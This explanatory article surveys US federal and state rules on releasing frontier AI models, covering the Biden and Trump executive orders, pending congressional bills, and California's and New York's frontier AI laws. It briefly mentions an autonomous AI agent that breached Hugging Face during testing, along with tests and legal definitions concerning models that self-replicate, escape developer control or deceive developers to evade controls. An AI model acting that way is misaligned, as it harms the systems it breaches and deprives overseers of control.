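# Federal rules on the release of frontier AI models in the United States

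## What rules on AI model releases regulate

Rules on AI model releases set out what a developer must do before or when it makes a new model available outside the company. Most of the debate in the United States is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of companies build. Legislators worry above all about catastrophic risk, the risk that a model could cause, or help someone cause, mass death or injury or very large property damage. Each law sets its own numerical thresholds for these harms.

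As of 4 December 2026, the public record shows no federal statute that requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a late-November survey by Tam, a lawyer, describes several proposals for mandatory duties, none of them yet law, and voluntary federal measures. One voluntary measure is an executive order on AI security that President Donald Trump issued on 2 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out licensing or preclearance.

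*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. There are other bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published the same day, found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

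### From training to general release

The first stage a rule can regulate is training, when a large cluster of computers spends weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer has to plan and pay for that computing in advance, so a rule can apply before the model exists. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from the risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

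Once a model works, the developer's own staff usually get to use it first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that companies increasingly use very capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company that speeds up its research with an unreleased model is already determining what it will release next, and when.

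Whether a rule on "deployment" covers internal use depends on how it is drafted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. But a company's lawyers can read the same word narrowly. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, working internal systems could also escape the rules entirely because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred.

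Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so on that reading the bill would not have covered it.

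Pre-release testing overlaps with internal use. Testers try to find out whether the model can do dangerous things, such as find and exploit software flaws or help someone with a biological weapon. The developer can run the tests itself, hire a contractor or let a government agency do it. These kinds of testing differ so much that saying only that experts tested a model before release means little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says readers need to know how much time outside testers had, how deep their access was, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose.

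Developers then release many models in stages, first to a small group of approved users and later to the general public. The 30-day window in the June order runs before the first stage, in which the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. If a rule applied only at general release, those partners would be using a model that the government had not yet seen.

After general release, a developer may still have to report incidents or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development, internal use or deployment where any of them poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so this one power could apply at every stage.

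A developer loses much of its control over a model after release if it publishes the weights. When a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten a filter, cut off a user or shut the model down. With an open-weight model, a shutdown order to the developer doesn't stop the copies people have already downloaded, and a user with some skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The developer also may not know how people use the model, which weakens any duty to report incidents. Nearly everything a regulator might want from the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

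This argument about timing doesn't settle whether developers should publish weights at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* associates open models with gains for competition, privacy and science, including safety research, which often requires outsiders to inspect the weights. It also acknowledges that malicious users may find open models easier to misuse. The European Union's AI Act reflects the same trade-off by exempting open models from its transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk.

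### What a rule can demand

The lightest duty is to publish information. A developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk in a frontier AI framework, and when it releases a model it publishes a transparency report (often called a system card) on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks. The argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody knows enough yet. Regulators who move early may entrench bad rules, those who wait may leave the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the expertise, so the law should first make them produce evidence that others can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law with a similar argument. However, a duty to publish does not prevent a company from releasing a model immediately after publishing an alarming report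 about it.

A duty to notify requires companies to give information to the government. This information can include commercial secrets or details of a vulnerability that should not be published. The notice may concern a model or an accident. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of very large models to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident.

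A duty to test adds an examination of the model, but it need not give anyone the power to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one such framework, which requires models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The Institute concludes that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, which seems right. If CAISI had too few staff to finish the test in time, the requirement would only delay the release briefly.

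An audit mostly examines the company, checking whether it does what its framework promises and how well its controls work. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would have private "independent verification organizations" do the assessing, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. An audit usually counts as a heavier burden than a test, but it may matter less for any single release, because an annual audit can fall months before or after the release.

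Some proposals would also require developers to wait before releasing or using a model. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a covered model before its first release, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which makes the requirement similar to a licence. However, MeriTalk notes that the developer may deploy the model if the government fails to finish in time. Amodei's proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would restrict internal use but might not affect public release.

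The strictest duty is to obtain approval, also called licensing or pre-clearance. The MONITOR Act would require it for each advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require companies to obtain a public charter to operate, as well as federal approval for each high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is so far a framework, and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

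People often confuse licensing, which requires government approval before release, with a power to block releases, which the SAFE AI Act would give to the Secretary of Commerce. In principle, both let the government stop a dangerous model, but they have different effects when the responsible office is overworked, undecided or closed. If the office doesn't act, a developer can release a model under a blocking power but not under a licensing rule. Supporters of licensing want uncertainty to count against release, and opponents fear that an agency could delay a harmless product for months by doing nothing.

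### Which models a rule catches

Nobody proposes to put every chatbot through this. A rule needs a trigger, and the two usual ones are training compute and measured capability.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's order applied above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective and quantifiable measure that allows early intervention. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

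A training-compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, so it can cover models that pose little risk and miss ones that are dangerous. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a fixed threshold that covers only the most advanced models in one year will cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

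Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through their choice of method. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do this: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute on each answer after training. The last has become important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls compute for pre-training, the first and long the dominant phase of training, a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because later reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while running now account for more of the result. Regulators also rely on the companies' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on them in any jurisdiction it examined.

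A capability trigger covers models based on what they can do in tests. The June order uses one, with a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. This is closer to what legislators care about, but a model can't be tested until it is built, and by then the developer may have been using it for weeks. The tests can also mislead. A model that answers exam questions about hacking very well may cross the threshold even if it is very bad at real attacks, and a dangerous model may fall short because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time. Testers also find only the dangers they think to look for, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the primary trigger for a pause and uses them to recalibrate the compute threshold.

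Researchers disagree about whether rules should use compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some favour them if governments implement them well, others would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The combined approach seems the most defensible, with compute as an easy first filter, followed by tests on the models it catches. *Beyond Training* also keeps compute as a pre-screen but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training.

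Some bills also use financial thresholds, partly to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act as introduced starts from 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with large revenues and AI spending, as *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* explains. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. That test may suit a power to shut down an established product, but it could hardly trigger review before release, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year.

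### Who makes the rules

Five federal actors recur in the cases:

- Congress passes statutes and sets the budgets of the agencies that apply them.
- The White House issues executive orders and negotiates voluntary agreements with companies.
- The Commerce Department would house the new regulator under all three of the leading bills.
- CAISI, a center within Commerce, evaluates AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
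- The NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can handle classified tests.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but it can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and a successor can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. CAISI's legal basis is similarly weak, because it exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have written it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

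A statute is harder to pass and harder to undo. It can give private companies new duties, set penalties for breaching them and override state laws on the same subject (preemption). It needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both are well short of two-thirds, and the Senate majority is also short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A release statute in 2027 will therefore need Republican votes, and very probably Trump's signature.

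Companies lobby all of these actors, which means they contact legislators and officials, often through paid specialists, to try to influence laws and government decisions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies whose in-house lobbying passes certain thresholds to register and to report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. They do not have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill.

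## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the Biden reporting rule

Congress began to seriously discuss licensing AI models in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Within six months there was a bipartisan outline for a licensing law, voluntary promises from the leading companies and an executive order. Only the order created a binding duty for developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

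### Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them which two or three rules they would adopt if they were in charge. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape from their developer's control, and he proposed audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

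Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from a commission. When he asked whether AI tools should be licensed too, Altman replied "We've been calling for this", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. But Altman's answers left open how the agency would work. Licensing a company is different from requiring a test for each model, and he didn't say what would happen if the agency was slow to judge a test.

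Marcus proposed a review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Before releasing a product to about 100 million people, a developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the argument. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, because a review of one company's product might miss risks from software that others built later. One of his examples was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let AI systems access the internet and source code. Someone built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT.

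Montgomery opposed a new agency. She argued that the government should regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and rely on existing regulators. Under questioning she conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later that a specialised agency might be needed. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules on use would be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also doubted licensing, saying she couldn't picture a scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

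Licensing was also in some tension with OpenAI's own case for releasing models. Altman told the senators that early releases give people and institutions time to understand the technology, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. A strict approval rule could lead to something like that sudden release if developers kept using unreleased models internally while they waited for approval.

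The law firm Pillsbury lists Senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch, Cory Booker and Graham among the supporters of an agency. Graham was the only Republican of the four. Congress did not create one, and by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House could move faster than Congress by asking companies for promises, which did not require a law. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September.

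The companies' main commitment on release was to have internal and external testers examine new models first, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. Most of this applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of the time, such as GPT-4, so the companies did not have to test existing products.

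It's not clear how much the commitments changed. Altman had already told the Senate in May that OpenAI spent more than six months examining GPT-4 after training it, and that it was working out its own standards along the way. Under the commitments a company still chose its testers and decided whether the results were good enough. The government had no power to stop a release, and there was no specific penalty for breaking a promise, although the Federal Trade Commission might in theory have treated a false public promise as deception.

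The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a statute covering those issues.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had led the May hearing. Blumenthal said at the hearing that companies should test their systems and disclose known risks before releasing them, SecurityWeek reported. In September the two senators went further and published an outline for a licensing law. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is dated 7 September, but Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates the announcement to 8 September.

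AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an outline about a page long, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by a model could sue its developer.

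The licensing requirement is less strict than it first sounds, because its conditions concern the developer's programmes and the outline does not require the oversight body to approve the test results for each new model. A licensed company could perhaps have released several models without seeking further approval. The outline also omits most of what such a law would need to work, including a definition of "sophisticated", a deadline for decisions and a standard for passing the tests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would need to define key elements before it could license AI developers properly.

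Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The subcommittee held another hearing on 12 September, where the witnesses included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Congress never enacted the framework, and in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

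President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave federal agencies instructions on subjects from hiring to civil rights. Section 4.2 contained the binding duties for frontier developers.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. These include the power to collect information from companies, and wilful refusal to provide it can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act within 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model".

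AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards, which makes sense because users often find ways around them.

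The order also included numerical thresholds, to be used until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) sets them as follows:

- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data**, such as DNA: more than 10^23 operations.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in machines located together in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

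A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs don't achieve the theoretical maximum speed, so it would take longer in practice, but a cluster of this size could clearly train a covered model within weeks. At maximum speed, it could reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. That threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even if it was trained with far less computing than a general chatbot.

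Developers of covered models had to report their training, including planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the company secured them. They had to give the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to reduce the risks. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no model on it.

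The red-team tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops technical standards. Until NIST had written it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim requirement covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so it's doubtful whether a company that had run none would have broken the rule, although the law firm Covington read the order as requiring red-teaming. After the order, Commerce set up an institute, which later became CAISI, that could test models only if their developers agreed.

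Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' computers. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Why this was not an approval rule

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to give the government "information, reports, or records" on "an ongoing basis". This duty began when a company planned its training and continued afterwards, with no deadline tied to public deployment. Even so, people have often described the order as a check before release. PPC Land (2026), for example, writes that developers had to share safety test results with the government before public deployment.

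The reporting rule could give the government earlier notice than a rule that applies only at release. But the order set no pass mark for the tests, required no waiting period, and gave Commerce no power to refuse a release. A company could report that its model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. Officials could have tried to persuade the company to wait, or looked for another law to use.

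The order did raise the possibility of stricter rules. It asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for a report on how AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with recommendations on regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of the relevant models. Those recommendations could include mandatory safety evaluations, but the request imposed no new duty on developers.

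### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce started with a survey, and in late January 2024 the White House said that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. An ongoing reporting duty needed a regular procedure, so on 11 September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, published a proposed rule.

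Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also notify BIS if it was acquiring a large computing cluster or planned to within six months. BIS raised the networking threshold for these clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. After a notification, BIS would send the company questions about the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

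This was still a reporting rule. The quarterly schedule did not depend on when a model was released, so a company could train and release a model between two notifications, provided it had reported the plan beforehand and answered BIS's questions on time.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store the information. The reports would have described the security of some of the world's most valuable model weights, so a leak from BIS could have helped the attackers that the rule was meant to guard against. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

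### The objections

Critics of the order questioned its legal basis from the start. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden had based testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War-era defence law. Critics worried that a president could use a statute about military supply to oversee a commercial technology that Congress had chosen not to regulate. The government answered that it was only collecting information, which the Act allows and which Commerce already did in its surveys of defence-related industries. That argument seems reasonable for a survey but less convincing for permanent quarterly reports on the behaviour of commercial models, and it would not have worked for a licensing rule. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

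Another objection, that small firms would struggle with the paperwork, was a more serious problem for the licensing proposals than for the order. Altman himself said that a new law should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, and he wanted to reserve intensive licensing for systems above a threshold. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the order's reporting duties might not affect most AI systems. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay for staff to handle the reporting. The biological threshold is harder to defend, because a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford 10^23 operations.

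At the May hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which systems a law should cover. Altman said that compute would be the easiest measure but perhaps not the best, and that the threshold would have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred capability thresholds, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. The order combined the two, defining dangerous models by capability and using compute as a temporary filter that Commerce could update.

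A specialised model trained on DNA might exceed the biological threshold of 10^23 operations and still not count as a dual-use foundation model, because the definition required broad training data and use across many contexts. Covington read the order as requiring a model to meet both the definition and the technical conditions. On that reading, the threshold would not have covered some of the specialised models it seems to have been written for.

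The most political objection was that big AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Meta had its own interest in opposing licensing, since it published the weights of its Llama models and a licensing rule might have made that difficult. But the concern was reasonable, because an agency would have needed experts, and many of them worked for the companies it would license. Kennedy asked Altman himself whether he would be qualified to administer the rules.

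Blumenthal and Hawley included strict conflict-of-interest rules in their framework for this reason. Such rules can stop officials from favouring a future employer, but they don't make a licence cheaper for a new competitor. The objection is much weaker against the order, because its reporting duty fell mainly on the largest developers and gave them no right that a smaller company lacked.

### The revocation

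Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. According to PPC Land, the new administration called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and argued that they would stifle innovation. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

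The revocation removed the instruction behind the BIS proposal, which Commerce never turned into a final rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it to require reports again.

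## State frontier AI laws and the campaign to override them

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the binding American rules written specifically for frontier model releases came from the states. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a third in July 2026. All three laws mainly require developers to publish information. Earlier bills in California and New York would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

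These laws also matter outside the three states because developers sell the same model across the country. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company could withhold a model from New York and California, but it would lose two very large markets to avoid paperwork requirements. In practice, a state rule on release works much like a national one, which helps explain why the White House and industry groups want Congress to override such rules.

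### SB 1047 and the ban on unreasonable risk

California legislators began with their strictest bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that it would have been the first American law to require companies that build large models to test them for safety, and that it met loud opposition in Silicon Valley. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day (encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

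The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost test would have mattered more as computing prices fell. Training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million when the price is $1 per 10^18 operations. Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations and still be outside the bill, which would have exempted some of the ordinary models that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers.

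Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

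SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered internal use, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law, so a developer could not have avoided it by keeping a dangerous model in-house and using it for research.

But the developer itself, not a licensing authority, would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and its signed statement of compliance would have been due up to 30 days after the model's first release or use. If the attorney general disagreed and sued, a court would have considered the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models. The fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have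 reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, so a judge might have ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

The ban's weakness was that nobody knew what "unreasonable" meant for a technology with so little history. Courts apply similar standards to doctors and carmakers, but they can draw on long experience of what careful ones do. A developer under SB 1047 might have learned what counted as unreasonable only by losing a lawsuit.

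Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for a different reason. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size, so a small model in a high-risk setting would escape the rules while a large one in a harmless setting would bear the full burden. Yet the law he signed exactly a year later dropped the ban and kept the 10^26 threshold he had objected to.

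### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the new law, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no cost test and covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including compute the developer later spends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the serious duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

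Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be very short, covering the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a few similar items. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that companies already publish are enough if they contain this information.

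SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A staged release to a few business partners would therefore normally require the report, but sending the model to an outside testing laboratory would not. Internal use doesn't require the report either, but large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

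SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

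The duty to publish a frontier AI framework preserves part of the old ban. A large developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and it must comply with its framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some danger threshold, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the modified framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a rule, release the model, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later.

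The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers are required to publish but face no fine under that clause if they don't. The clause also doesn't provide for an injunction against a release. A large company probably worries more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit from someone the model has harmed, than about the fine.

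The law relies heavily on companies' own reports, so its whistleblower rules may be one of its more important parts. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. The law also prohibits developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

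Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 probably did not meet the definition, since a break-in of that kind injures nobody and likely does far less than a billion dollars of damage. To qualify, it would have to fall under the remaining category, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

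### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the ban, so a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed on its own. The bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

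The bill also addressed a gap in compute thresholds. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less compute. RAISE as passed would have covered a distilled model if its training compute cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no such rule, although a distilled model might be nearly as dangerous as the model it came from.

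Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The legislature passed the amendments by 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

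The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the amending bill, repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. The new text dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and the rule on distilled models before either had applied. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general lost the express power to seek an injunction.

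Incident reporting also became narrower. The original version covered the theft of model weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require that anyone had been hurt. The amended version uses California's definition, so New York officials will receive fewer reports of near misses, which are usually the most useful for preventing accidents.

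New York kept or added a few provisions that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not examine the model. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

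Hochul's criticism of the original bill was partly fair, because the bill left "unreasonable risk" as vague as SB 1047 had. Legislators could have kept the ban and defined the term more precisely, for example by listing test results that would rule out a release. They chose the California text instead, which at least gave companies nearly the same duties in both states.

### Illinois adds an audit

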